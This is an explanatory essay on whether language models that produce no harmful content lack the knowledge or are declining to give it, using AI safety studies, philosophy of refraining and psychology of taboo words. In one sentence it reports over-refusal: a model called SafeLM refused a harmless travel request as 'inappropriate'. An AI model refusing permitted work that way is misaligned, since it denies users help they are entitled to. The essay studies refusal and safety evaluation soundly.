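# Ignorance and refusal of harmful content in language models

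## What separates not knowing from declining?

A large language model produces text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time, after learning from an enormous body of writing, some of it hateful or dangerous. A model that produces no harmful text, even on request, may never have learned what it would need to write it, or may have learned this but decline. People draw a similar distinction between innocence and self-restraint. The difference matters for AI safety because ignorance and refusal call for different safeguards. Developers create ignorance mainly by choosing what a model learns from, and refusal mainly by training how it responds.

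A six-year-old who has never heard a particular slur does not say it, and neither does her grandfather, who has known it since his schooldays. His avoidance is not unusual, since *Taboo language across the globe*, a study by many laboratories, found that raters in most of its samples counted slurs among the most taboo or offensive words. Now suppose a user asks a language model for a tirade against the group the slur targets, and the reply does not contain the word.

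The grandfather, the child and the model are all silent in the same way, so to tell them apart we have to ask what each would do in other circumstances. Suppose an editor compiling a dictionary of abusive language asks each of them for the slur and explains what it is for. The grandfather would probably write it down, perhaps reluctantly, but the child couldn't, because the child doesn't know it. We can't tell from a page the model wrote without the slur whether the model is more like the grandfather or the child.

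*Ignorance* here means that a model lacks the concept or information that some content requires, so it cannot produce the content no matter how anyone asks. *Inhibition*, or declining, means that the model has what the content requires but does not produce it. *Refusal* is the visible form of inhibition, a reply stating that the model will not help. These definitions cover only what a model could state or do and what it actually does. Philosophical accounts of refraining require more, and whether a program can know or decline anything in the full sense is a separate dispute.

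The wording of a reply is a poor guide to whether a model doesn't know the answer or is declining to give it. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a taxonomy of refusals, examined 144 bare refusals from OpenAI's GPT-4o and found that 72% were identical, following the template "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." The word "can't" suggests inability, which is usually not the reason for such a reply. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore grades harmful-intent refusals and capability limitations separately. One reply can contain both. A model may also explain that it cannot carry out an action and then indicate how to do it, which is a limitation without a refusal.

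To study this resemblance, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 matched sets of questions for *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. For example, a question about how to find someone's phone number can concern an invented person, about whom there is nothing to know, or a real person whose privacy is at stake. The six models in the study did not answer either kind of question. They replied to both in similar words, and their internal activity overlapped heavily but was not identical. Son and colleagues call both replies refusals. By the definitions above, only the reply that protects a real person is a refusal, and the other is an admission of ignorance.

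A safety test that counts harmful answers gives the same good score to a model that declines a request and one that misunderstands it. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports an automated audit of 200 Chinese and Hindi answers, from four fairly small models, that had passed as non-harmful. The audit classed 40.0% of them as genuine refusals. Another 51.5% either cited the language as a reason not to answer or failed to give a usable answer.

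### Four senses of "unaware"

Calling a model "unaware" of harmful content can mean at least four things, and arguments about safety sometimes slide between them.

A model may fail to produce harmful content because it lacks the relevant concept. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), trained on text intended to date entirely from before 1931. Such a model has no notion of a digital computer, so a request for a computer virus would make no sense to it, just as a slur means nothing to a child who has never learned it.

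A model may also understand a concept but lack the related facts or know-how. Most people know what a bomb is but could not build one. *Deep Ignorance*, a paper from the research group EleutherAI about models with deliberate gaps in their training text, gives the example of a model that does not know how to make a bomb, which would be of little help to a bomb-maker even if it never refused.

A third sense concerns the ability to recognise that a request or text is harmful. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested this with 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the community concerned had judged whether each post used the slur as an insult or in its reclaimed sense, as an expression of pride or fellowship. Eight language-model systems then classified the same posts. Their agreement with the majority of annotators was between −0.10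 and 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. The systems processed the slurs without trouble but mostly could not tell when a slur was used as an insult, which is enough to establish that these are different abilities. The posts are hard cases, however, and results from models as old as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 reveal little about how well current ones would do.

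People show a milder version of the gap. *Dutch taboo norms* gathered ratings for 672 words, and how taboo a word was accounted for 68% of the variation in how insulting it was. Some words, such as "orgasm", were rated taboo but hardly insulting. So the grandfather's knowledge that a word is off limits is not quite the same as seeing the injury in it. Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat something harmless as improper. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that a model called SafeLM refused a request involving a trip to Japan on the grounds that a Shakespearean style would be inappropriate.

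Finally, a model may have no tendency to produce the content. When the grandfather writes a shopping list, the slur does not occur to him, so he has nothing to hold back. What a model tends to do is usually called its *propensity*. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice requires developers to examine sources of risk beyond a model's capabilities, including its propensities.

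Only the lack of a concept and the lack of facts count as ignorance as defined above. A model that fails to recognise harm may be more likely to produce it. If a model has no tendency to produce harmful content, there may also be no restraint to find, at least until someone asks for that content. The table lists some combinations. Its entries for models describe possible cases, and the misjudged slur is the best documented of these.

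| Case | Has the concept | Has the facts or know-how | Recognises the harm | Tends to produce it unasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child who has never heard the slur | No | No | No | No |
| Adult who knows it and will not say it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model that can print the slur and misjudges when it insults | Yes | Yes | No | Either |
| Model that spots a question about a weapon and never learned the answer | Yes | No | Yes | No |
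| Model that knows the slur and is writing out a recipe | Yes | Yes | Either | No |

### Where in training each condition arises

Training a language model begins with *pretraining*. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word). Training then adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Over billions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, styles and a good deal of know-how, because these help it predict text. The result is a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives and has no special training in answering or declining questions.

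*Fine-tuning*, also called post-training, comes next and shapes how the model behaves, typically with examples of requests and suitable replies. It uses far less data. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model on about two and a half passes through a corpus of 54 billion tokens, then made it conversational with as few as 1,000 examples. Training a model to refuse can take even fewer. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) uses 80 harmful requests, each paired with one of eight short refusals, and 80 ordinary instructions with helpful answers, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. The eight refusals do not contradict or replace what the model learned about the subjects of those requests. There is therefore no obvious reason for that knowledge to vanish, although whether it survives intact has to be tested.

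The blog post *Filtering vs finetuning* describes pretraining as "learning knowledge" and fine-tuning as "learning behavior". On this view, ignorance comes from pretraining and inhibition from fine-tuning, so a developer who wants ignorance has to use *data filtering*, which means removing chosen documents or words from the corpus before pretraining starts. The post favours fine-tuning. It compares the choice to raising a child who will oppose racism, and recommends teaching the child about racism and how to combat it rather than avoiding the subject. The author reasonably calls the analogy "very imperfect", since parents can't control everything their child hears the way a developer can select training data.

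The picture is a useful first approximation, but inhibition can start in pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes RefuseWeb, a dataset that recasts harmful web pages as dialogues in which an assistant declines and explains why. The model trains on these dialogues along with the rest of the corpus. *Beyond Safe Data* adds reflections on safety to the pretraining text and tests the base model before any fine-tuning. The attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests with which a model complies, fell from 9.89% to 2.92% with one version of the method and 1.01% with another. The comparison model, trained without these reflections, still failed to comply with about nine in ten harmful requests, so something other than this training accounts for most of its non-compliance.

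A model can also pick up knowledge as late as fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues wanted a model with no knowledge of anything after 1913, and they warn that ordinary fine-tuning data would reintroduce the modern world through its vocabulary and style, even where it contains no modern facts. They therefore built every reply from words in an old source text, plus a short list of function words. Levine and colleagues used a present-day model as a judge during fine-tuning and found that an earlier version of talkie wrote in listicles afterward. Their filter on the pretraining text also missed some later material, so the finished model learned some details of the Second World War. Developers who aim for this kind of ignorance may only partly achieve it.

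### If the restraint were lifted

The dictionary editor's request was an informal *counterfactual test*, which checks whether the content would appear if the restraint were lifted and everything else stayed the same. If it would, the model was inhibited; otherwise, it was ignorant. Lifting the restraint might mean giving a person a good reason to answer or a promise of confidentiality. With a model, it might mean providing a legitimate context for the request, or comparing the model with an earlier version that had not yet learned to refuse.

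The condition that "everything else stayed as it was" is essential. If someone whispers the slur to the child and she repeats it, that doesn't show she was holding it back before. EleutherAI's experiments show how easily someone could make the same mistake about a model. Its filtered models, whose training text left out material related to biological weapons, scored close to random guessing on questions in that field. When the question came with a passage containing the relevant information, they did nearly as well as an unfiltered model. Similarly, the talkie project's models learned nothing about computers from their pre-1931 training text, but after seeing a few Python functions they can occasionally write a correct one-line program of their own. In both cases the new condition supplied some of what the models lacked, so their success isn't evidence that they were holding back earlier.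 "However anyone asks" therefore has to exclude requests that contain the answer.

A model can also produce harmful content by luck. A program that printed random letters would eventually print a slur without knowing the word. A single appearance is therefore weak evidence of knowledge, and any test needs a standard of reliability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how models acquire reasoning, provides one by defining capability through the probability *P* that a model solves a given task. If *P* is negligible, the model is incapable of the task. If *P* is at least some fixed positive δ, the task is feasible for the model, which rules out lucky guesses. The model succeeds occasionally on tasks between these two levels. A model in this range for some harmful content is neither clearly ignorant nor clearly informed. The definition doesn't determine the value of δ, and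 for dangerous content one might reasonably set it very low.

Partial knowledge also predicts how soon a model learns a fact. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned a model on a medical catalogue's identifier codes for symptoms and signs of disease. The model learned codes for which it already had a strong latent association sooner than those with a moderate one, mostly within four to eight passes through the data. The paper therefore treats learning a fact as a rate rather than a yes-or-no outcome.

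The test often involves lifting a model's restraint through further training, which can also teach the model things it didn't know. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, distinguish fine-tuning that elicits a latent capability from fine-tuning that instils a new one, and point out that a latent capability and an absent one can look identical beforehand. They propose measuring, in bits, how much a model learns from its new training data. For each example, they record how badly the model predicted the right answer before learning from it, subtract how badly the finished model predicts the answers to new examples of the same kind, and add up the differences. A latent capability may need very little data to surface, which is why researchers measure how quickly a model relearns. But the number of examples alone can mislead. Donoway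 and colleagues use a toy model to show that a single example may resolve a great deal of uncertainty about a rule, so a capability that appears after one example was not necessarily there before.

Refusal also comes in degrees. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) sorts replies into full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance and full compliance, but merges these into two categories for part of its analysis. A model might explain in general terms why a substance is dangerous but leave out the quantities, either because it is withholding them or because it doesn't know them.

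How much these gradations matter depends on the content. A slur is a single word, so a model that can produce it reliably has the complete content. Instructions for a weapon involve many steps, and a model may know most of them, be unsure of others and lack one that is essential. If such a model didn't refuse, it would produce only part of the instructions correctly, and an accurate description of its abilities would specify which part.

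## How do philosophers tell innocence from self-restraint?

People leave countless things undone at any moment, but only some of these omissions count as refraining. In the third chapter of *Norm and Action* (1963), the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright says that a person forbears to do something on a given occasion if he can do it but does not. By this definition, nobody forbears to change the weather or to close a window that is already shut, because neither can be done.

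"Can" here means know-how. A person who can open complicated locks succeeds on most tries, so fumbling one open once is not enough. Von Wright uses "capacity" only for the power to acquire an ability one lacks. The child who has never heard the slur has the capacity to say it, since she can make all its sounds and could learn the word in a second. But unlike her grandfather, who can say the word and forbears, she lacks the ability and at present cannot even try, so she is not forbearing.

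By this definition, he is forbearing to say the slur even while he writes his shopping list and isn't thinking about it. He is also forbearing to recite every poem he knows by heart. Von Wright offers this as only the weakest sense of the word and defines stronger ones by adding the conditions that the person knows he could do the thing, chooses not to, and feels tempted to do it anyway. The grandfather meets all of these conditions only occasionally, perhaps when he is tempted to say the slur in a quarrel with a neighbour.

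Unwillingness and inability can also occur together. Von Wright imagines a man on the bank of a river who doesn't know that it is too wide for him to swim. If he stays on the bank, he forbears to try to cross, but he does not forbear to cross. Someone might likewise sincerely decline to sing an abusive song from his schooldays without realising that he has forgotten most of the words and couldn't sing it even if he changed his mind.

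Von Wright also distinguishes between preventing an act and disabling the person who would do it. Prevention makes the act impossible on one occasion but leaves the ability intact, while disabling destroys the ability. A hand over the grandfather's mouth prevents him from saying the slur, while a stroke that erased the word from his memory would disable him.

Later accounts ask what a person must do or intend in order to refrain. Randolph Clarke's *Freedom, Responsibility, and Omitting to Act* discusses Myles Brand's 1971 example of a policeman who holds his arm tensely at his side to stop himself from shooting a fleeing suspect. For Brand, a person refrains by doing one thing in order to prevent himself from doing another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inaction versus Refraining/Forebearing* gives a similar and widely endorsed analysis in logical notation, RF*p* = BA¬BA*p*,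 which means that an agent refrains from bringing about *p* if she brings it about that she does not bring about *p*. The child does nothing to keep the slur back, so she does not refrain on Brand's account either. The grandfather refrains if he bites his tongue in the quarrel, but not while he writes his list.

Clarke thinks that refraining often takes less effort. Someone who reads a "Fresh Paint" sign and leaves the paint alone need not hold her hand back, and she may not even have decided to leave it alone, because she never wondered whether to touch it. Clarke's *Negative Agency* proposes conditions that together are enough for refraining. The person has the ability and opportunity to do the thing and believes that she can. She intends not to do it, this intention prevents the act without taking away her control over it, and she is aware that she is not doing it. The grandfather in the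 quarrel meets these conditions, but the child fails the first one and could hardly form an intention about a word she has never met.

The shopping list is harder to classify. Clarke says he has refrained from smoking for twenty years and is never tempted, and he thinks any credit he deserves covers the whole period, including the hours he was asleep. If the grandfather once resolved never to use the slur, he has arguably been refraining for decades, even while writing a shopping list. If he never made such a resolution, he may be refraining only in von Wright's weakest sense.

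### Resisting a desire and having none

Clarke after twenty years and the policeman with the rigid arm both refrain, but only the policeman has to struggle. In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle treats such a difference as one of character. He reports the common view that a *continent*, or self-controlled, person knows that his desires are bad and can use reason to resist them. In his chapter on continence and keeping a resolution, he says that neither this person nor a *temperate* one acts against reason for the sake of bodily pleasure. But the continent person would enjoy doing so, while the temperate person would not and has no bad desires to resist.

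Aristotle also argues that continence is admirable only if the desires it resists are both strong and bad. Resisting good desires would be a bad habit, and resisting weak ones would be no great feat. In the strict sense, he applies "continence" and "incontinence" to bodily pleasures, and he says we call someone incontinent "in anger" only because of a resemblance. Holding back a slur in a quarrel is therefore self-control in his extended sense.

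Neither the temperate person nor the child feels any pull towards the forbidden thing. But Aristotle holds that temperate people deliberately choose what they do, while in Book III he says that children act voluntarily but do not choose in this sense. The temperate person knows what she is passing up and does not want it, whereas the child has no attitude to the slur at all. Knowing something without being inclined to act on it is therefore a third condition, besides ignorance and resistance. The grandfather is probably in this condition on most days.

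Philosophers dispute how sharply this condition differs from self-control. In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) argues that the difference is one of perception. For a virtuous person, the moral requirement *silences* the reasons for acting badly rather than outweighing them. A brave person who sees that she must stay at her post does not count the danger as a reason to leave. In someone who merely controls himself, desire clouds his view of the situation. In the quarrel, silencing would mean that the grandfather does not see the slur's power to hurt the neighbour as even a slight reason to use it.

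Baxley, in *The price of virtue*, objects that acting virtuously can mean losing something of value, and that a wise person recognises the loss. This seems right about the brave person, who may lose her life and would be foolish not to notice. It is less convincing about the grandfather, who loses nothing worth having by not calling his neighbour a slur. Some of McDowell's critics give up silencing and hold that the absence of inner conflict is enough to distinguish virtue from self-control. *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control* replies that if virtue can involve real loss, a virtuous person may justifiably feel bad about it, and virtue then differs from self-control only in degree. We can still describe the grandfather as not tempted without appealing to silencing. But temptation comes in degrees, so many people will fall somewhere between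 resisting and not being inclined.

### When "I can't" expresses character

In Erica Jong's novel *Fear of Flying*, the narrator's brother-in-law asks her for a sexual favour. She says she can't. He thinks she means she doesn't know how and offers to teach her, so she has to explain that her morals won't allow it.

Bernard Williams's 1993 essay *Moral incapacity* examines incapacities like the narrator's, which we ascribe when we say, usually as praise, that someone could not act in a certain way. Williams also mentions the person who could not have done something because it would never have occurred to him, but mainly to set that case aside. Such a person cannot report the incapacity himself, because he would have to think of the act to do so. Williams adds that being unable to think of something may be a virtue, but it may also be a failing, "a kind of feebleness". He cares more about whether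 the incapacity belongs to the person's character.

Williams uses deliberation to tell a moral incapacity from a merely psychological one. Someone terrified of heights may conclude that she ought to climb a ladder and still be unable to, whereas someone with a moral incapacity reaches "I can't" by considering what to do. *Moral incapacity and deliberation* (1999) tests this idea on Martin Luther's claim that he could do no other. A sceptic will say that Luther could have recanted. Two further difficulties are that moral incapacities might conflict and that in some apparent cases nobody deliberates. The paper answers the last by requiring only that deliberation be possible.

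The sceptic is right that Luther had the ability in von Wright's sense, since he presumably knew how to recant. Moral incapacity is therefore compatible with knowledge and is much closer to forbearance than to ignorance. It also depends on how the person understands the act. The grandfather might be incapable of calling his neighbour by the slur and still be able to spell it for the dictionary editor.

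### The worth of innocence

John Milton had little respect for untested virtue. His *Areopagitica* (1644) opposes an order of Parliament that required official approval before a book could be printed, partly because of what censorship would do to readers. Milton argues that trial purifies people, and that trial comes through what is contrary to virtue. A person who does not know what vice promises, and so has never rejected it, has only "a blank virtue, not a pure". He adds that sin and virtue have the same matter, so a state that removes one removes just as much of the other. His model is Guyon, the knight of temperance in Spenser's *The Faerie Queene*, who passes through scenes of temptation so that he can see and know vice and still abstain.

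Milton's argument counts against treating the child's silence as an achievement, but not necessarily against temperance. He asks people to understand the attractions of vice and prefer something better, which they could do without being strongly tempted. He makes an exception for children, who lack the skill to handle dangerous books. He accepts that others may urge children to avoid these books, but doubts that anyone can keep the books from them by force.

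Plato gives a reason to protect innocence for a time. In Book III of the *Republic*, Socrates says that a doctor benefits from having been ill, because doctors treat bodies with their minds, which a sick body need not damage. But a judge governs minds with his own mind, so he should grow up without any wrongdoing of his own. Socrates admits that decent young people are easy to deceive, so he wants judges to be old and to have learned about injustice late, by studying it in others. A judge who has committed many crimes is good at spotting people like himself but wrongly suspects honest people, because he has no model of honesty to go by.

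Julia Driver's *The Virtues of Ignorance* (1989) defends ignorance in a different way. She argues that modest people underrate themselves to some extent, so modesty is a virtue that consists partly in not knowing something. If she is right, virtue does not always require knowledge. But ignorance of one's own merits is not ignorance of evil, so her argument supports the child only indirectly. Elizabeth Anscombe's *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958) defends knowing about an evil act without being inclined to do it. She refuses to argue with anyone who thinks it an open question whether to have an innocent person judicially executed, and says that such a person has a corrupt mind. A person who never considers this act may still know exactly what it is.

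Plato's judge is therefore the strongest case for innocence, but even he has to lose it before he can judge. Milton is mostly concerned with what people deserve credit for and Plato with what makes them reliable, so one can accept much of what both say. The child deserves no credit for not saying a slur she doesn't know, but her parents may still be sensible not to teach it to her.

### The guard and the thief

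Book I of the *Republic* contains an argument that someone who protects things well must also be dangerous. Polemarchus says that justice means helping friends and harming enemies, and that a just man is useful for keeping money safe. Socrates gets him to agree that the boxer who is best at landing a blow is also best at guarding against one, that the person who can ward off a disease can also secretly cause it, and that a good guardian of an army can also steal the enemy's plans. Socrates concludes that whoever is good at guarding a thing is also good at stealing it, so a just man who is good at guarding money is a kind of thief. Polemarchus rejects the conclusion but can no longer say what he meant.

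One can accept the whole argument and still deny that the just man is a thief. Aristotle holds that a skill can be used for opposite ends, as a doctor can use medicine to heal or to poison, whereas a state of character cannot. In the *Metaphysics* he says that desire or choice must determine which way someone uses a skill. The just man might then know everything a thief knows and differ from him only in what he chooses. The grandfather is in the same position, since he knows the slur at least as well as a bigot does.

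Guarding and stealing may also require different skills. Von Wright treats preserving something and changing it as different types of act, and argues that the ability to do one does not logically imply the ability to do the other. People can kill, for example, but cannot raise the dead. A watchman who sits on a strongbox and shouts when anyone approaches may guard it very well without being able to pick its lock. By von Wright's reasoning, the watchman's ability to guard the money implies only that he could also let it go, because anyone who can do a thing can also forbear to do it.

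Polemarchus therefore conceded too much, although the comparison between guards and thieves has some merit. A guard who has never heard of skeleton keys will not look for one in a visitor's hand, but recognising one takes much less knowledge than making one. How much he must know about theft depends on how the thieves work and on whether he can keep everyone away from what he guards.

### When ignorance excuses

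In Book III of the *Ethics*, Aristotle excuses people who are ignorant of the particular circumstances of an act, such as what they are doing and to whom. Merope, for example, nearly killed her son because she took him for an enemy, and a man set off a catapult when he only wanted to show how it worked. A child who picks up a slur in the playground and repeats it at dinner has the same kind of excuse, because she does not know that she is insulting anyone. An adult who knows that the word insults people but sees nothing wrong with that has no such excuse, because Aristotle blames people for not knowing what they ought to do.

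He also blames people who are responsible for their own ignorance. Some lawmakers doubled the penalty for offences committed while drunk, on the grounds that the offender could have stayed sober. They also punished ignorance of laws that people ought to know and could easily learn. Thomas Aquinas later gave this idea its usual vocabulary in the *Summa Theologiae*. Ignorance is *invincible* if no reasonable effort would have cured it, and the person is then excused. It is *vincible* if the person could have cured it, and it is a fault if he was also obliged to. Aquinas thinks it is even worse to want to stay ignorant in order to sin more freely.

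Criminal law has a similar concept called wilful blindness. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a driver had brought 110 pounds of marijuana across the Mexican border in a secret compartment of his car. He admitted knowing about the compartment but said he did not know what was in it. The appeal court upheld his conviction, holding that deliberate ignorance is as culpable as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court required that a defendant both believe that a fact very probably exists and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Careless people do not meet this standard, nor does the child, who suspects nothing.

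Philosophers disagree about when people are to blame for ordinary carelessness. Some sceptics argue that a person is to blame for a wrong done in ignorance only if she is to blame for the ignorance, and that people seldom are. Clarke rejects the first claim in *Omissions* (2014). According to Nelkin and Rickless's review of the book, he thinks it is enough that the person was free in failing to act and that her lack of awareness fell below a standard suited to her abilities and situation. Clarke suggests that her past record helps to set this standard, so someone who usually remembers the milk is at fault for forgetting it. Nelkin and Rickless object that a person with a good memory who seldom bothers to use it would then face a very low standard and escape blame, which seems wrong. A standard based on what she could have remembered would avoid this result.

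A person can choose ignorance without being wilfully blind. Suppose a chemist turns down a course on nerve agents so that nobody can ever force or persuade her to make one. She has deliberately stayed ignorant, as Jewell did when he avoided a fact so that he could carry on with his crime, but she avoided a skill so that she could not commit one. Her decision not to learn was forbearance, but her later failure to make nerve agents is not, because she cannot make them. The tests to apply to a language model are whether it has the ability, whether it in any sense recognises what it withholds, whether it has an inclination to overcome, and whether someone chose its ignorance.

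## What happens in people who hold back what they know?

When the grandfather holds back a slur in a quarrel, he may feel that he was about to say it and stopped just in time. Psychologists can test whether this happens, because stopping a word late may affect a speaker's timing or body even though nobody hears the word. The child has no slur to stop, so she should show none of these effects.

### Stopping a taboo word before it comes out

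The main method is to provoke slips of the tongue. A volunteer silently reads a few pairs of words that begin with the same two sounds, such as "find lion" and "feel litter". The volunteer then sees a pair with those sounds reversed, such as "lame finger", and a prompt to say it aloud. Occasionally the volunteer follows the earlier pattern and says "fame linger".

Motley, Camden and Baars (1982) included word pairs that would become obscene if a speaker swapped their first sounds. *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring* describes the experiment and gives the example of "tool kits", which becomes vulgar when swapped, and "tool carts", which does not. Volunteers made fewer vulgar slips than harmless ones. The experimenters also recorded galvanic skin response, a change in the skin's electrical conductance that accompanies arousal. It was higher for pairs that could produce a taboo slip,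 even when the volunteer read them correctly.

The usual explanation is *covert editing*, in which speakers form the vulgar phrase in inner speech, notice it and block it. Fewer slips alone would not establish this, since vulgar phrases might form less readily. The skin response makes that alternative less likely, because the volunteers were reacting to something they had neither seen on the screen nor said. But a skin response only indicates arousal, so it doesn't show how or when they stopped the phrase.

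Later experiments have not consistently reproduced the first finding, partly because slips are rare. Wagner-Altendorf, Gottschlich and colleagues (2020), in *The Suppression of Taboo Word Spoonerisms Is Associated With Altered Medial Frontal*, gave 32 German students 304 chances each to slip. The students averaged 1.38 neutral slips and 0.65 taboo ones, a significant difference based on about 65 slips in all. An earlier experiment by Severens and colleagues found more taboo slips than neutral ones. Thieffry, Olyff and colleagues (2023), in *Running away from phonological ambiguity, we stumble upon our words*, tested 55 people in French, collected only 37 slips and found no significant difference.

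Reaction times may be a better guide, since every correct answer has one. Robert, Weiblen and colleagues (2024) found in *Slips of the tongue in patients with Gilles de la Tourette syndrome* that people started speaking later when they risked a taboo slip, even though they then said the right words. The evidence from brain waves is less consistent. Wagner-Altendorf and colleagues saw a stronger negative wave over the front of the head in the taboo condition, but the difference was significant at only one of the six electrodes they examined. Robert and colleagues did not find this difference in their healthy volunteers.

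People also take longer to name a picture when a taboo word appears next to it. *The neurobiology of taboo language processing* gives two explanations. One is that an inner monitor checks speech more strictly after detecting a taboo word, and the other is that taboo words grab attention. The second explanation works less well for the slip experiments, where no taboo word appears on the screen, because the word would have to form in the speaker's mind before it could grab attention.

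If covert editing is real, a person who knows a forbidden word can speak politely while the word is active in her mind. She should also slip occasionally, especially when busy. Nooteboom and Quené (2008) cite an experiment by Hamm, Junglas and Bredenkamp in which slips became more common when a second task taxed the volunteers' control. Someone who had never learned the word should be no slower and no more aroused with "tool kits" than with "tool carts". She would also have no reason to stop the slip if it began, although it might be less likely to begin, because slips tend to produce real words and this would not be one for her. These predictions about someone who doesn't know the word are inferences, because the experiments tested adults who presumably knew the words.

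### Swearing that survives brain damage

In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca described a patient named Leborgne who had lost almost all his speech. He could say "tan" and the oath "Sacré nom de Dieu!" ("sacred name of God"). The neurologist John Hughlings Jackson later noticed that such patients swore when annoyed but could not repeat the oath when asked.

Jackson's patients reveal a problem with the dictionary editor test. A patient could fail to say an oath for the editor, even after hearing why he wanted it, and then say it when he stubbed his toe. The editor might have concluded that the patient didn't know the word. Failure to answer even a reasonable request is therefore weaker evidence of ignorance than it seems, because a person may have a word in a form that only some circumstances bring out. By von Wright's standard, the patient isn't forbearing either, because he can't say the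 oath at will.

Timothy Jay's chapter *Propositional Speech, Nonpropositional Speech* explains the pattern by where the brain produces each kind of speech. The left hemisphere builds new sentences, including original insults, while the right hemisphere and deeper structures produce automatic swearing. A patient known as E.C. could still say "Goddamnit" after surgeons removed his left hemisphere. Gainotti (1972) compared 80 patients with left-hemisphere damage and 80 with right-hemisphere damage. Swearing was common among patients with left-sided damage who reacted to their condition with anger and distress, but 70 of those with right-sided damage did not swear at all.

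In these cases, a patient may swear because their memory for swear words has survived, or because the injury damaged the part of the brain that would have held them back. Jay thinks both are true of people with left-sided injuries. The case of Phineas Gage, whose frontal lobes were injured in a famous nineteenth-century accident, is closer to a pure loss of restraint. He began to swear inappropriately and stopped following social rules he had kept before. Jay warns that most of the evidence comes from patients and that researchers need to test healthy people as well.

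People who start swearing after a head injury must already have known the words, even if they rarely used them, because the injury can remove restraint but cannot teach new words. Similarly, a learner who had acquired harmful material and learned to hold it back would be at risk of revealing it if anything damaged that restraint. The same damage might make someone who had never acquired the material rude or reckless, but she still wouldn't know the material.

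### What Tourette's syndrome adds

Tourette's syndrome, which causes involuntary movements and sounds called tics, seems to show something similar without an injury. Only a minority of patients have involuntary swearing, or *coprolalia*, though popular accounts often treat it as the main symptom. *Simple and Complex Phonic Tics in Tourette Syndrome* reports that, among 558 new cases from seven countries, 19.3% of males and 14.6% of females had coprolalia at some point. Some patients think the obscene word without saying it, which suggests that having an intrusive word and failing to hold it back are separate problems.

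Patients who do swear often keep some control. In *I swear it's not Tourette's!*, Müller-Vahl, Nilles and colleagues (2026) cite a British series of 53 patients who swore mostly at home or in public lavatories and often disguised the words or used euphemisms. To disguise a word, a patient must know the word and how others will hear it, so this is partial inhibition, like the partial refusals described earlier.

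Robert and colleagues gave the slip task to 19 people with Tourette's and 23 without it, expecting the patients to block taboo slips less well. The patients averaged 0.58 taboo slips and the comparison group 0.22, but with so few slips the difference was not significant. Only three of the 19 patients had coprolalia (involuntary swearing), so the experiment provides little evidence about people who have it.

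Müller-Vahl and colleagues now doubt that most coprolalia is a tic. They propose that it more often indicates functional tic-like behaviour, a separate condition whose outbursts often start suddenly after the age of 12 and depend heavily on context. Many patients have both tics and functional tic-like behaviour. If they are right, coprolalia is a poor model of failed inhibition, although patients still have to know the words they shout. Brain injury provides better evidence of what happens when inhibition fails.

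### Does trying not to think of something backfire?

Besides trying not to say a word, people can try not to *think* of something, and many people believe the attempt defeats itself. Daniel Wegner and colleagues tested this in 1987 with an image from Dostoevsky, a white bear. In the standard version of the experiment, people spend several minutes thinking and signal whenever a white bear comes to mind. One group first has to keep the bear out of mind, and later both groups may think about anything. Surprisingly, people who had suppressed the thought went on to have it more often than people who had not, an effect called *rebound*.

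Wegner explained the return of suppressed thoughts by two mental processes. One takes effort and looks for other things to think about. The other takes almost no effort and checks whether the unwanted thought has returned, which keeps that thought easy to bring to mind. When the person stops trying or is too busy, only the checking continues and the thought comes back. Researchers have reported this rebound for thoughts about food and pain, and for stereotypes. The stereotype findings would be more relevant to someone trying not to think in slurs.

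The evidence for a rebound has weakened. *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression*, a 2001 meta-analysis of controlled studies, found a small to moderate rebound. Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, also found one. But Niczyporuk (2025), in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, points out that the effect ran in the opposite direction in 46% of the cases Wang and colleagues analysed. It was also no longer significant once they corrected for small-study bias, which can arise when small experiments with striking results are more likely to be published. Purdon (2020), in *Thought Suppression*, complains that psychologists accept the effect as fact although the results are highly inconsistent.

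People usually think less about the bear while they are trying not to think about it. But if they have to do something demanding at the same time, they may think about it more often than if they had not tried. So even without a rebound, suppression can fail when a person is distracted.

The instruction itself may cause part of the difficulty. Anderson and Huddleston argue that people told not to think of a white bear have to remember what they are supposed to avoid. Niczyporuk replies that people in these experiments mostly succeed anyway, and that in daily life we often know exactly which thought we want to be rid of. For someone who has never heard of the forbidden thing, the instruction would be the problem because it would introduce them to it, just as a parent teaches a child a new word by saying it while forbidding it.

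Some evidence also links suppressing thoughts to poor mental health. People who score high on the White Bear Suppression Inventory report more depression, anxiety and obsessive symptoms. But the questionnaire asks both about trying to suppress thoughts and about having unwanted ones, and studies that separate the two mostly link the symptoms to the unwanted thoughts. Niczyporuk concludes that suppression can help or harm depending on the person and the situation. None of this suggests that being polite does the grandfather much harm. He is also only holding back a word, and can still think about it as much as he likes.

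### Does holding back turn into forgetting?

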